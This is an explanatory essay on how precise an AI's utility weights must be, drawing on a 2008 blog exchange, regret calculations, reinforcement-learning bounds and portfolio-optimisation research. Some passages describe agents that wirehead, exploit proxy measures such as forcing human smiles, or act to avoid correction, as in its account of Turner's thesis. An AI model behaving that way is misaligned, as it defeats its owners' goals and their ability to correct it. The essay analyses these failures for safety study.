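# How precise does a utility function need to be? Approximate value measures and errors in weights

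## What does it mean for a utility function to be precise?

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use such functions to describe how people choose, and AI researchers use them to describe a machine's goal. An agent that cares about several goods needs a weight for each one, a number that sets how much that good counts against the others. Nobody can say exactly what those weights should be. In August 2008, a commenter on a blog about rationality wrote that this matters rather little for AI.

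The comments appeared under a post on a different subject, *Magical Categories* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. He was criticising Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and to reward them when they recognise it. Yudkowsky objected that any set of labelled examples fits a vast number of different concepts. A machine trained on smiles might also count tiny molecular pictures of smiles, and fill the galaxy with them.

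The commenter thought that early AIs were far more likely to maximise the worth of the companies that built them than anything to do with happiness, and that a utility function in dollars "seems fairly unambiguous". When someone mentioned hyperinflation, he switched from dollars to wealth, meaning access to resources, and suggested measuring it in gold, silver or barrels of oil. Another commenter replied that any definition of wealth close to what a person really wants would take a huge number of value judgements. He answered that the measure need not be "particularly precise to be effective", and that the number of grams of gold you could buy would work pretty well. For serious use he would choose a portfolio of the chemical elements, space and energy, in proportion to expected needs, "but it would matter relatively little how the elements were weighted". He suggested that you wouldn't really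 care about ending up with slightly more gold than you could use if you were still a billionaire.

The commenter was almost certainly Tim Tyler. One reply addresses him as "Tim", and he links to an essay on Tyler's website, *The Awakening Marketplace*, that he had expanded from one of his comments. In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tyler urges people to think hard before they settle on a utility function for superintelligent agents, because the choice could permanently "mess up our civilization's values". So the 2008 claim is best read narrowly, as a claim about the proportions among goods already on the list.

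### Optimisers, proxies and regret

An optimiser is an agent or procedure that picks whichever available option scores highest on its objective. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, describes the textbook version, the expected utility maximiser. It considers its possible actions, computes their consequences, rates the outcomes with a utility function, performs the action it expects to score highest, and repeats. An optimiser does not need a mind, since a route planner that returns the quickest road is also an optimiser.

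The numbers in a utility function attach to outcomes in the world, and this caused some confusion in the 2008 exchange. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, which may hijack its own reward function, from an agent whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". Such hijacking is informally called wireheading, a word Tyler applies in *The Wirehead Problem* to agents that short-circuit their reward systems and get the pleasure without doing the useful task. In the thread, he thought his critic was predicting wireheading, and he answered that his AI would pursue real resources rather than inflate an internal counter. The critic said Tyler had misread him. His complaint was that the function itself might fail to pick out what its designers wanted, and that an agent can judge what is counterfeit only by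 the function it has. That complaint applies even if the agent never wireheads, and it is the one that bears on precision.

Take the simplest case, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of goods:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the amount of the first good in some outcome, and w₁ is its weight, which is how much a unit of it counts relative to the other goods. Suppose U represents what the agent's owner really wants. Nobody has U written down, so the agent maximises a proxy, an objective that stands in for the true one. The loss from using the proxy is called regret. It is the true value of the best option the agent could have reached minus the true value of the option it chose.

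In an invented example, an agent can choose among three bundles of gold and energy. Its owner values a unit of energy twice as much as a unit of gold, but the agent weights them equally.

| Bundle | Gold | Energy | True score (weights 1 and 2) | Proxy score (weights 1 and 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 22 | 14 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 19 | 10 |

The agent takes A, but the owner would have been best off with B, and the regret is 2. The proxy could have avoided this without being exact. If gold keeps a weight of 1, any weight on energy between 1.5 and 5 leads the agent to choose B, and the regret is zero. The proxy has this tolerance partly because the agent has only a few options. An agent that can reach every mixture between A and C along a smooth curve will shift its choice a little with every change in the weights, and the regret from that shift has to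 be calculated separately.

### How much precision the theory asks for

When each option leads to a known outcome, only the ranking of the outcomes affects the choice, not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the true scores of options A, B and C are 20, 22 and 19. An agent that maximises 2, 3 and 1 instead, or the squares of the true scores, still chooses B. A utility function can therefore be far off in every value and still produce perfect choices, if it ranks the outcomes correctly.

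Gambles ask for more. Consider three outcomes: the owner ends up with nothing, with a million dollars, or with a billion. Give "nothing" the number 0 and "a billion" the number 1. An agent that values each dollar equally puts the million at 0.001, so it will give up a certain million for any chance of a billion better than one in a thousand (with nothing as the alternative). A cautious owner might put the million at 0.9 and refuse the same gamble unless the chance of winning were above 90%. Both functions rank the three outcomes identically, yet they part ways over nearly every gamble anyone could offer. The fact that separates them is a ratio of differences:

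(U(million) − U(nothing)) / (U(billion) − U(nothing))

This ratio equals the probability of winning the billion at which the agent is indifferent between gambling and keeping the million. The agent's utility function is imprecise to the extent that its ratio differs from the owner's true ratio. If the true ratio is 0.90 and the agent uses 0.85, the owner and the agent disagree only about gambles whose chance of success is between 85% and 90%.

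John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function U. These choices determine U except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales. Replacing U with aU + b, for any positive a and any b, therefore doesn't change the agent's choices.

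Multiplying all the weights in a weighted sum by the same positive number doesn't change the objective. Weights of 1 and 2, for example, give the same objective as weights of 10 and 20. The owner of an agent with n goods therefore has to get n − 1 ratios right, and it doesn't matter if all the weights are 30% too high. The meaning of a weight also depends on the unit used to measure the good. An owner who switches from grams of gold to kilograms must multiply the weight on gold by 1,000 to keep the same objective.

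Regret is arbitrary in the same way. With weights of 10 and 20 in the example above, the agent's mistake has a regret of 20 instead of 2, although the agent made the same choice and the owner is no worse off. A regret figure alone therefore can't show whether an error was serious. One remedy is to convert regret into a budget-equivalent loss, which is the share of its resources that an agent with exact weights could give up and still do as well as the agent with wrong ones. If bundle B can shrink evenly, that share is 2 out of 22, about 9%, whatever scale the owner uses.

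Rescaling also reveals an ambiguity in Tyler's proposal. His portfolio could be a unit of measurement, with the agent adding up the market value of everything it owns and calculating how many copies of that basket the total would buy. If prices are the same in every outcome, changing the basket only multiplies every score by a constant. A plan that ends with two billion dollars scores higher than one that ends with one billion, whether the agent divides both figures by the price of gold, oil or some mixture. On that reading Tyler understated his case, since the weighting would not matter at all. That condition is hard to meet, though, for an agent rich enough to move prices.

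The portfolio could instead be a shopping list, which tells the agent what to accumulate and in what proportions. His remark about surplus gold only makes sense on this reading, because a yardstick, used only to measure value, wouldn't leave anyone with too much of anything. The weights on a shopping list affect what the agent does, so "relatively little" is a claim about how large the regret is, and it could be true or false.

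### Wrong weights, missing items and exploitable measures

Calling an objective imprecise can mean several things, which we can distinguish with some notation. We can write the proxy as V = v₁m₁ + v₂m₂ + … + vₙmₙ, where vᵢ is the weight the agent gives to the i-th good and mᵢ is its measurement of how much of that good there is. The measurement might be a market price, a count or the output of a face detector.

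A weighting error is a fault in the v's. The item is on the list, but it counts for too much or too little relative to the rest. One commenter under *Magical Categories* asked what would happen if people trained an AI towards something just like goodness, except that it valued animal welfare far more, or far less, than they do. That AI's utility function includes animal welfare, and the AI may measure it accurately, but the function gives it the wrong weight relative to other things.

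An omission is something the owner cares about that is missing from the list. A portfolio of elements, space and energy has no entry for the owner's health, so an agent that maximises it will give up any amount of her health for one more gram of gold. Algebraically, the missing item has a weight of zero, but this differs from a large weighting error because no percentage correction makes zero positive, and an owner who checks the listed weights one by one will never find the missing item. Tyler's *The Awakening Marketplace* acknowledges that money is an inaccurate proxy for what humans want, and says that a comprehensive portfolio might limit the damage but that a complete one would be "extremely challenging" to create. The remark about weights in the 2008 thread doesn't help with omissions, since it concerns only items already on the list.

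An exploitable measure is a fault in the m's. The measure tracks the real thing under ordinary conditions, but the agent finds a way to raise the reading without increasing the thing itself. In Yudkowsky's example, Hibbard's machine learns exactly which human expressions count as smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it can wire human faces into permanent smiles. The result would be horrible even if the weight on happiness were perfect and the list complete. The replies to Tyler about printed currency and oil vouchers describe the same kind of fault.

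Actual cases often involve more than one kind of error. *The Awakening Marketplace* describes an agent that values gold and strip-mines the planet to rubble to find it, after which the market value of gold collapses. The fault could lie in the weight on gold, the absence of a habitable planet from the list, or the use of today's gold price as a measure of wealth. It helps to ask which repair would have prevented the damage. If gold was the only thing the agent valued, lowering its weight would not have been enough, because the rescaling rule makes all positive weights equivalent when the list has only one item.

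### Effective for whom?

Tyler writes that a rough measure can be "effective", which can mean two things, and an agent can easily be effective in one sense but not the other. In the first sense, an agent is effective if it succeeds at gathering resources. This requires very little accuracy in the weights. An agent that counts wealth in gold and an agent that counts it in oil would both want capital, information and good forecasts, and either might become enormously rich. The objective as a whole needs equally little accuracy, since an agent whose goal no human shares could be just as good at getting rich.

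In the other sense, the agent is effective if the people who set its goal get what they wanted. Tyler's question about the billionaire uses this sense, because the "you" in it is the owner. The question also assumes, without saying so, that a billionaire with too much gold can sell some and buy what she lacks. Her own preferences, which are exact by definition, then determine what she ends up with, so the agent's weights only have to be good enough to get her something she can trade. This requires that the agent hand over the resources and that there still be somebody to trade with. If the agent itself decides what the resources are finally for, no later step corrects its weights.

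One reply to Tyler went to the opposite extreme, arguing that the AI would have to know what people want at least as well as they do in order to produce wealth in the sense they care about without sacrificing other things they want more. At that point, people could forget about wealth and ask for what they want. Years later, another commenter in the same thread asked how roughly people could approximate human value "before all value is lost". He had in mind a machine that controls the future, where no owner would be left to sell the surplus gold.

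## How much does an optimiser lose when its weights are slightly wrong?

An agent choosing among three bundles of gold and energy could misjudge the weight on energy by quite a lot and still pick the right bundle. Suppose instead that the agent can trade gold off against energy smoothly, and can reach any amounts g and e for which g² + e² = 100. The owner still values a unit of energy twice as much as a unit of gold, so the true score is g + 2e. Now every error in the weight changes the choice at least a little. (Like the other worked examples below, this one is a fresh calculation and not a published result.)

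| Agent's weight on energy | Gold chosen | Energy chosen | True score | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (correct) | 4.47 | 8.94 | 22.36 | 0 |
| 1.8 (10% too low) | 4.86 | 8.74 | 22.34 | 0.09% |
| 1.6 (20% too low) | 5.30 | 8.48 | 22.26 | 0.45% |
| 1.0 (50% too low) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 21.21 | 5.1% |

A weight that is 10% too low lowers the owner's score by less than 0.1%. A weight that is 20% too low makes the loss nearly five times as large, and an agent that treats the two goods as equally valuable loses about 5%. A 5% loss is equivalent to a 5% smaller budget, because shrinking the whole curve by 5% also shrinks the best score by 5%.

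### Why a near miss costs so little

The reason is standard calculus. Let x be a single dial that the agent can set, such as the share of effort that goes into energy, and let x* be the setting that is truly best. If the agent misses by a small distance d, the true value it gets is approximately

U(x* + d) ≈ U(x*) + U′(x*)·d + ½U″(x*)·d²

At the top of a smooth hill the slope U′(x*) is zero, so the middle term vanishes. The remaining term, ½|U″(x*)|d², is the regret, where U″ measures how sharply the hill curves at its peak. Doubling the distance d quadruples the regret. Decision analysts call a peak with little curvature a flat maximum, since an agent can miss it by some distance and lose almost nothing.

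This fact is closely related to the envelope theorem in economics. When a weight changes slightly, the best attainable score changes, to first order, by the same amount as the old choice's score. Re-optimising adds only a second-order amount.

With several goods, a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, H, replaces the single number U″, and the regret becomes −½dᵀHd. The curvature can differ greatly by direction. An owner might hardly notice a swap of gold for silver but suffer badly from an equally large swap of water for gold.

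All this concerns a miss of a given size, and an error in a weight isn't yet a miss. Say the agent gives one good a weight that is too high by a, and let g(x) be the amount of that good at setting x. The agent then maximises U(x) + a·g(x), and it stops where U′(x) + a·g′(x) = 0. That happens at a distance of about a·g′(x*)/|U″(x*)| from the true best. Putting this distance into the regret formula gives

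regret ≈ a²·g′(x*)² / (2|U″(x*)|)

The loss still grows with the square of the error, but it is now inversely proportional to the curvature. A sharper peak increases the loss from a given miss, but it also keeps the agent closer to the peak. If the curvature doubles, the agent misses by half the distance, so the squared distance falls to a quarter. Each unit of squared distance loses twice as much value, so the total loss halves. Errors in the weights do the most damage when the owner's true preferences are nearly flat, because a small error then moves the agent a long way from the peak.

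The argument holds only if the peak is smooth. The three-bundle example has no slope, and the regret stays at exactly zero until the error crosses a threshold, then jumps.

### A portfolio of four resources

Tim Tyler's 2008 claim was about a portfolio of resources, so consider an owner who wants gold, energy, land and water. Each costs one dollar a unit, and she has $100. Her utility is logarithmic:

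U = 0.4 ln(gold) + 0.3 ln(energy) + 0.2 ln(land) + 0.1 ln(water)

With logarithms, doubling the amount of a good always adds the same value, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. She gets the most value when the last dollar spent on each good adds the same value. An extra dollar on a good adds wᵢ/xᵢ, which is the same for all four goods only if she spends on each in proportion to its weight. She should therefore spend $40, $30, $20 and $10.

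Her agent gives gold a weight of 0.5 (25% too high), energy 0.25 (17% too low), land 0.15 (25% too low) and water 0.1 (correct).

| Resource | True weight | Agent's weight | Best purchase | Agent's purchase | Contribution to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | 0.40 | 0.50 | 40 | 50 | −0.0893 |
| Energy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 30 | 25 | 0.0547 |
| Land | 0.20 | 0.15 | 20 | 15 | 0.0575 |
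| Water | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0.023 |

Each entry in the last column is the true weight times the logarithm of the best purchase divided by the actual one. Since purchases are proportional to weights, the total is

regret = w₁ ln(w₁/v₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/v₂) + … + wₙ ln(wₙ/vₙ)

where w stands for the true weights and v for the agent's. Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they use it to measure how far one set of proportions lies from another. It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise, so no wrong set of weights can beat the right one by luck.

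Cutting all four purchases by a fraction L changes the score by ln(1 − L), because the weights add up to 1. Setting this equal to −0.023 converts the loss into a share of the budget, L = 1 − e^(−0.023), or 2.3%. An owner with exact weights and $97.70 would do as well as this one with $100. Halving all the errors would reduce the loss to 0.6%, and doubling them would raise it to 9.3%, which is close to the squared pattern above. An agent that ignored the weights and spent $25 on each good would lose about 10%.

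The negative entry for gold is relevant to Tyler's remark that nobody would mind having slightly more gold than they could use. The extra gold does the owner some good, but she loses overall because the agent spent $10 on it that should have gone to energy and land.

Large errors have different effects from small ones. Suppose the agent has the ratios among gold, energy and land exactly right, but gives water too little weight and scales up the other three to keep the total the same.

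| Agent's weight on water (true weight 0.1) | Budget-equivalent loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 45% |

Even a hundredfold error leaves her with more than two thirds of the value, which seems like a lot for someone who has a tenth of a unit of water and wanted ten. This happens because utility is logarithmic, so each further tenfold cut in her water subtracts the same amount of utility. Real people probably don't value water this way, since below some amount they die. The loss approaches 100% as the weight approaches zero. A weight of exactly zero is an omission, which works differently.

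The same formula appears in the theory of gambling. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how a gambler should size repeated bets to make the logarithm of his capital grow as fast as possible. If he spreads all his money over the horses in each race, he should split it in proportion to their chances of winning, whatever the odds. If the true chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% but he splits his money 50–25–15–10, the logarithm of his capital grows by an average of 0.023 less per race, the same divergence as before. The loss is small for a single bet, but it compounds, and after 30 races he typically has about half the money of a gambler who knew the true chances.

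### How easily one good replaces another

Logarithmic utility is only one possibility. Economists describe how easily one good can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is near zero for goods that people need together, like left and right shoes, and large for goods that are almost interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. A standard utility function in which σ is the same for every pair of goods is

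U = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The logarithmic case is the limit as σ approaches 1. The loss has a simple form when the errors are small. Let eᵢ = ln(vᵢ/wᵢ) be the log error in a weight, which is about 0.1 when the weight is 10% too high.

At unit prices the agent buys each good in proportion to vᵢ^σ, so a log error of eᵢ in a weight causes a log error of σ·eᵢ in the quantity bought, apart from an adjustment, the same for every good, that keeps the agent within its budget. If σ is 5, a weight that is 10% too high leads the agent to buy roughly 60% too much of that good relative to the rest. If σ is 0.2, it buys only 2% too much.

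The second step is from purchases to value. Expanding U around the best purchase, as with the single dial, gives a fractional loss of 1/(2σ) times the variance of the log errors in the quantities, where each good counts in proportion to its share of the best budget. The quantity errors are σ times the weight errors, so their variance is σ² times as large. Multiplying σ² by 1/(2σ) gives

fractional loss ≈ (σ/2) × variance of the log errors in the weights

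The formula uses the variance rather than the average squared error because scaling all the weights together doesn't change what the optimiser chooses. In the four-resource example the variance is 0.046, and half of that is the 0.023 from before. If an agent's weights are typically 10% off, the variance is about 0.01 and the loss is about half a percent at σ = 1.

For the same errors, then, an agent loses more when the goods are closer substitutes. This runs against the intuition that mistakes matter less when one thing will do as well as another. The intuition isn't wrong, but it fits a different mistake. Imagine an agent that does no maximising and simply holds the four resources in the proportions 50–25–15–10, because somebody told it to. Its quantities are then wrong by a fixed amount whatever σ may be, and the loss is 1/(2σ) times the variance. The exact figures for both mistakes, with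 the best budget shares held at 40, 30, 20 and 10%, are these:

| σ | Agent maximises with the wrong weights | Agent holds the wrong quantities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 0.5% |

(The approximations give 11.5% for the two largest entries, so they overstate the loss once it stops being small.)

Tyler proposed holding resources "in proportion to your expected needs", which sounds more like a list of quantities than a set of weights for a maximiser. If so, the right-hand column applies, and his claim is weakest for resources that people need together. In the extreme case, σ = 0, the owner can use only as much of anything as her scarcest resource allows. She has 15 units of land instead of the 20 in the best plan, so she loses 25% of the value. Her surplus gold is useless to her, which is the situation Tyler described as having more gold than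 you could use.

### When the whole budget goes to one item

At the other extreme, the goods are perfect substitutes and utility is the weighted sum U = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If the budget is fixed and every good costs $1 per unit, the agent spends everything on the good with the highest weight. Suppose the correct weights are 1.01 for energy and 1.00 for gold, but the agent gives gold a weight of 1.02. It then spends the whole budget on gold when it should have bought only energy, and the owner gets about 1% less utility.

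So the choice can be entirely wrong while its value is nearly right. There is a guarantee, too. Suppose every weight is positive and correct to within a fraction ε, so that each vᵢ lies between (1 − ε)wᵢ and (1 + ε)wᵢ. Let i be the truly best good and j the one the agent buys. The agent chose j, so vⱼ is at least vᵢ, and therefore

(1 + ε)wⱼ ≥ vⱼ ≥ vᵢ ≥ (1 − ε)wᵢ

Dividing through shows that the good the agent bought is worth at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best one. If the weights are right to within 10%, this is 0.9/1.1, or about 82%. With 1% errors the agent keeps at least 98%, and with 25% errors at least 60%. The same reasoning applies to any set of options, not just those within a budget, as long as the amounts are never negative.

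The 82% is a worst case, in which the agent undervalues the best good by the full 10% and overvalues another good, worth 82% as much, by the same percentage. Still, the loss can now be about 2ε, which is proportional to the error rather than to its square. Halving the error halves this worst-case loss, whereas on a smooth peak it would cut the loss to a quarter.

The guarantee also depends on every weight being positive. Many objectives subtract harms from benefits, and then a percentage error in each part can become a much larger percentage error in the difference. Take a project with 100 units of benefit and 122 units of harm, each with a true weight of 1. Its true value is −22, so the agent should reject it. If the agent overweights the benefit by 10% and underweights the harm by 10%, it computes a value of 110 − 109.8 = 0.2 and goes ahead. It gets −22 when doing nothing would have given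 it zero, so it can't be guaranteed to keep 82%, or any other percentage, of the best value.

### A limit that holds for any strength of optimiser

A different guarantee survives harms, kinks and curves of every shape. It limits the error in the total score rather than in each weight. Let U be the true utility and V the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most ε on every option the agent can reach. Call the truly best option x* and the agent's choice x̂. Then:

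1. U(x*) ≤ V(x*) + ε, because the two scores differ by at most ε at x*.
2. V(x*) ≤ V(x̂), because the agent picked the option with the highest proxy score.
3. V(x̂) ≤ U(x̂) + ε, because the two scores also differ by at most ε at x̂.

Putting these together gives U(x*) ≤ U(x̂) + 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. This standard argument holds for any number of options and any search method that finds the highest proxy score. The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose ε is 1, the best option is worth 100, and another is worth 98. If the proxy scores both at 99, the agent may choose the second and lose 2.

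To apply this to weights, suppose that each weight is off by at most 0.01 and no reachable option contains more than 100 units of goods and harms together. Then each option's total score is off by at most 1, so the regret is at most 2. These figures are large or small only relative to the range of values at stake.

This result depends on the proxy's error being small on every option the agent can reach. Accuracy on average, or on all the options anyone has examined, is not enough. A proxy that meets the condition today may also stop meeting it once the agent can reach more options. Errors that are not uniformly small raise separate problems for strong optimisers.

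### Many decisions in a row

Agents usually make a sequence of choices, collecting some reward at each step. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by rewarding them, often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. If the proxy reward is off by at most ε at every step, then the total for any plan is off by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

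The two-sided argument above then applies to whole plans, and the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If rewards run from 0 to 1, the error per step is at most 0.01, and γ is 0.99, then the largest possible total is 100 and the regret is at most 2. If γ is 0.999 instead, the largest possible total is 1,000 and the regret is at most 20. The maximum regret grows as the agent looks further ahead, but it remains 2% of the largest possible total.

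The calculation is even simpler for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. *Learning Efficiently Function Approximation for Contextual MDP* (2022) studies sequential problems in which the rewards vary with an observable context. It proves that for every policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation), the expected error in value from approximate rewards is at most a term proportional to H plus a small fixed allowance, so the errors add up from step to step rather than multiplying.

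This result assumes that the agent plans perfectly with its slightly wrong rewards. If the agent instead has slightly wrong estimates of each action's long-run value, the limit on its loss is much looser. As part of a proof, *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that if an agent falls short of the best action by at most δ at every decision, its total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), because the discounted shortfalls can sum to that amount.

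If an agent's long-run estimates are off by up to 1 and the best possible total is 100, the two-sided argument shows that it may choose an action 2 points worse than the best, and may do so again at every later decision. With γ at 0.99, the limit on its total loss is 2/0.01 = 200, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the best possible total. A reward error of 0.01 per step also adds up to at most 1 over the whole future, but the limit on the resulting loss was only 2. In this respect, rough weights in the definition of the goal are much safer than equally rough forecasts of how well each action will turn out.

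### Selling the surplus gold

Tyler's billionaire can also sell her surplus gold. In the four-resource example, the agent leaves her with 50 units of gold, 25 of energy, 15 of land and 10 of water. If prices haven't changed, she can sell 10 gold and buy 5 energy and 5 land, which gives her exactly the portfolio she wanted and reduces her regret to zero. If she pays a 2% fee to sell, the fee on $10 of gold is 20 cents, so she loses about 0.2% of her budget instead of 2.3%.

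Trade helps far more when the error is large. The agent that underweighted water a hundredfold leaves her with 0.1 units of it. To correct this, she has to sell $9.90 worth of other resources, and the fee is again about 20 cents. Trade therefore cuts her loss from 31% to 0.2%. The shape of her utility function now hardly matters, because what she pays depends only on how much she has to exchange and the fee for exchanging it. The same is true of goods she needs together, for which wrong quantities caused the largest losses without trade.

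All this assumes that the price stays up while she sells. One commenter who answered Tyler under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the gold in Fort Knox is often valued at the market price per ounce, although nobody could sell all of it without sending the price "into a nosedive". In the four-resource case, she holds 50 gold and 15 land, so an extra unit of gold adds 0.4/50 = 0.008 to her utility and an extra unit of land adds 0.2/15 = 0.0133. Selling gold for land is therefore worthwhile only if gold fetches more than 0.008/0.0133, or 60%, of its old price. An ordinary billionaire will never come near this limit, but an agent that has bought up most of the world's gold might.

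An agent that controls everything has nobody to sell to. It can still convert one resource into another physically, for instance by building a solar farm on surplus land, but only as efficiently as the technology allows. If conversion is impossible, the losses in the tables apply in full. Tyler's "relatively little" still describes the loss from slight weighting errors in a logarithmic portfolio. But the hundredfold error then loses 31%, and the wrong quantities of complementary goods lose up to 25%, so his description fits those cases only if there is a market.

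The remaining way to recover is for somebody to correct the agent's objective before it has used up its options. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) measures how much this can reduce the loss. He defines regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst totals the agent could achieve, so rescaling the reward doesn't change it. Suppose the agent is never corrected and can't learn the true reward, which might be the exact reverse of the one it assumes. Then no policy can guarantee to lose less than half the gap, because a policy that loses a given share under one reward loses the remaining share under the reverse.

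Correction improves on this if the agent can undo what it has done. Turner proves that if a supervisor corrects the agent after t steps, and the agent can then certainly return to its starting point within k steps, the loss is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the true reward. When γ is 0.99, this limit is just under 10% if t + k is 10, and about 63% if t + k is 100. The proof assumes that the supervisor can switch the agent to any policy. Turner calls this optimistic and notes that an agent may act to avoid correction.

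To recover from a mistake in its reward function, an agent must be able to reverse its earlier choices. In one example, such a mistake leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, and the equipment stays broken even though the designers fix the function at once. When an agent has to make an irreversible choice early on, and its owner might turn out to prefer either outcome, no policy can avoid the largest possible worst-case loss.

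## What do investment portfolios show about wrong weights?

The losses calculated so far are for invented owners. Losses can be measured for real investors, because they have used optimisers with uncertain inputs for decades and anyone can check how the chosen portfolios did. The standard method comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who worked out in 1952 how to divide money among risky assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and how widely the return varies around it.

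Mean-variance optimisation, as economists call it, needs an expected return for each asset, a variance for each asset (the square of its volatility, the typical size of its swings) and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. With 25 assets that makes 350 numbers. The output is the share of the money to put into each asset. Investors call these shares "weights", which is confusing here, because they are quantities like the amounts of gold and energy in the earlier examples. The optimiser chooses the shares x₁ to xₙ that maximise

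μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + … + μₙxₙ − (γ/2) × variance of the portfolio

where μ₁ is the first asset's expected return above the interest on cash, and γ says how much the investor dislikes risk. The result is itself a rate of return. It is the certain return that the investor would find exactly as good as the risky portfolio, known as the certainty-equivalent return. If she knew the returns in advance, the problem would have the solution that *Portfolio Optimization with Estimation Errors* (2024) calls trivial, which is to put everything into the asset with the largest return. The variance term is what makes the optimiser spread the money.

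### Wrong forecasts and wrong values

Nearly all the evidence from finance concerns errors in forecasts, such as expecting 9% from a fund that will return 8% on average, rather than errors in what the investor values. The investor's values enter the formula only through γ.

An error in γ, the investor's risk aversion, is fairly harmless unless it is far too low. If she can borrow freely, the best share of each risky asset is proportional to 1/γ, so a wrong γ changes how much she invests in risky assets but not their mix. If she holds c times the right amount, she loses (1 − c)² of the certainty-equivalent return that investing could have brought her. She loses 0.8% of it when γ is 10% too high and 11% when γ is 50% too high. Setting γ too low is more dangerous. If γ is half what it should be, she holds twice the right amount and loses the whole gain.

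The evidence on forecasts is still relevant to weights, because μ₁ multiplies x₁ just as a weight would. The same wrong number leads an optimiser to the same choice, whether it came from a bad forecast or a misjudged value. The way an error changes the choice in finance therefore also applies to other objectives.

The size of the errors in portfolios does not carry over to utility functions in general. Suppose an asset has a volatility of 20% a year and a true expected return of 8%. Its average return over ten years will typically miss the true figure by 20/√10, or 6.3 percentage points, so an investor who uses that average as a "weight" will typically be wrong by about 80%. Tim Tyler's 2008 claim was about a rough weighting of resources that people know they need, and optimised portfolios are a much harsher test than that. Investors do have the advantage that they can eventually detect a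 bad forecast from future returns, whereas an agent cannot learn from market returns that its owner cares more about energy than about gold.

### A different portfolio with almost the same value

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example with two assets. Both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so they are nearly the same asset. The best portfolio is half of each. But if an investor estimates the first return at 9% instead of 8%, the optimiser puts 635% of her money into the first asset and −535% into the second. A negative share means short selling, which is borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less.

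The example gives only the portfolio shares, but it is easy to calculate how much the mistake hurts performance. The last column gives the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of a portfolio's return relative to its risk. It is the expected return above cash divided by the volatility.

| Portfolio | First asset | Second asset | True expected return | True volatility | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
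| Correct inputs | 50% | 50% | 8% | 19.9% | 0.401 |
| Wrong input, no short selling | 100% | 0% | 8% | 20.0% | 0.400 |
| Wrong input, short selling allowed | 635% | −535% | 8% | 25.9% | 0.309 |

The investor who can't sell short moves half her money because of the error, but her Sharpe ratio falls by only 0.25%. With short selling, the same error lowers her Sharpe ratio by 23%. Errors of this size are ordinary. The difference between these two assets' returns has a volatility of about 2.8% a year, so an estimate of the average difference from ten years of data would typically be off by 0.9 percentage points.

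The loss formulas showed that errors in weights do the most damage where the true score is nearly flat, as it is when the investor swaps one asset for a very similar one. The ban on short selling stops the optimiser after it has moved 50% of the money, but it doesn't improve the forecast.

Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, studied the same contrast in general. When the only restriction was that the shares add up to the budget, their formulas indicated that a change in one asset's expected return could have an extreme effect on the portfolio's make-up, expected return and variance. When they also ruled out negative shares, the make-up remained extremely sensitive, but the portfolio's return and risk barely changed. The number of holdings that changed is therefore a poor guide to how much an investor lost, and is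 most informative when nothing limits the size of the positions.

### Which errors cost the most

In 1993 Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba compared the effects of errors in expected returns, variances and covariances. They took ten randomly chosen stocks from the Dow Jones index, with monthly returns from 1980 to 1989, and treated the historical estimates as the truth. They then added errors to one kind of input at a time, re-optimised the portfolio without short selling, and calculated the cash-equivalent loss, which is the fall in the portfolio's certainty equivalent as a fraction of the best portfolio's. This measure is much like the budget-equivalent loss for gold and energy. Errors in expected returns caused over ten times as much loss as errors in variances, and over twenty times as much as errors in covariances.

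Part of the reason is that the optimiser compares a stock's expected return with the risk that buying more of it would add. The expected return is one number, so a 10% error in it shifts that side of the comparison by 10%. The added risk is a sum of many terms, one for each stock already in the portfolio, so a 10% error in a single variance or covariance shifts it much less, and errors in several of them partly cancel.

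These ratios come from ten stocks in one decade, and other stocks or periods could give different ones. *The Relative Impact of Errors in Means and Covariances for Portfolio Optimization* also finds that a stock investor should focus on estimating returns, but that covariances become relatively more important when her forecasting skill is low.

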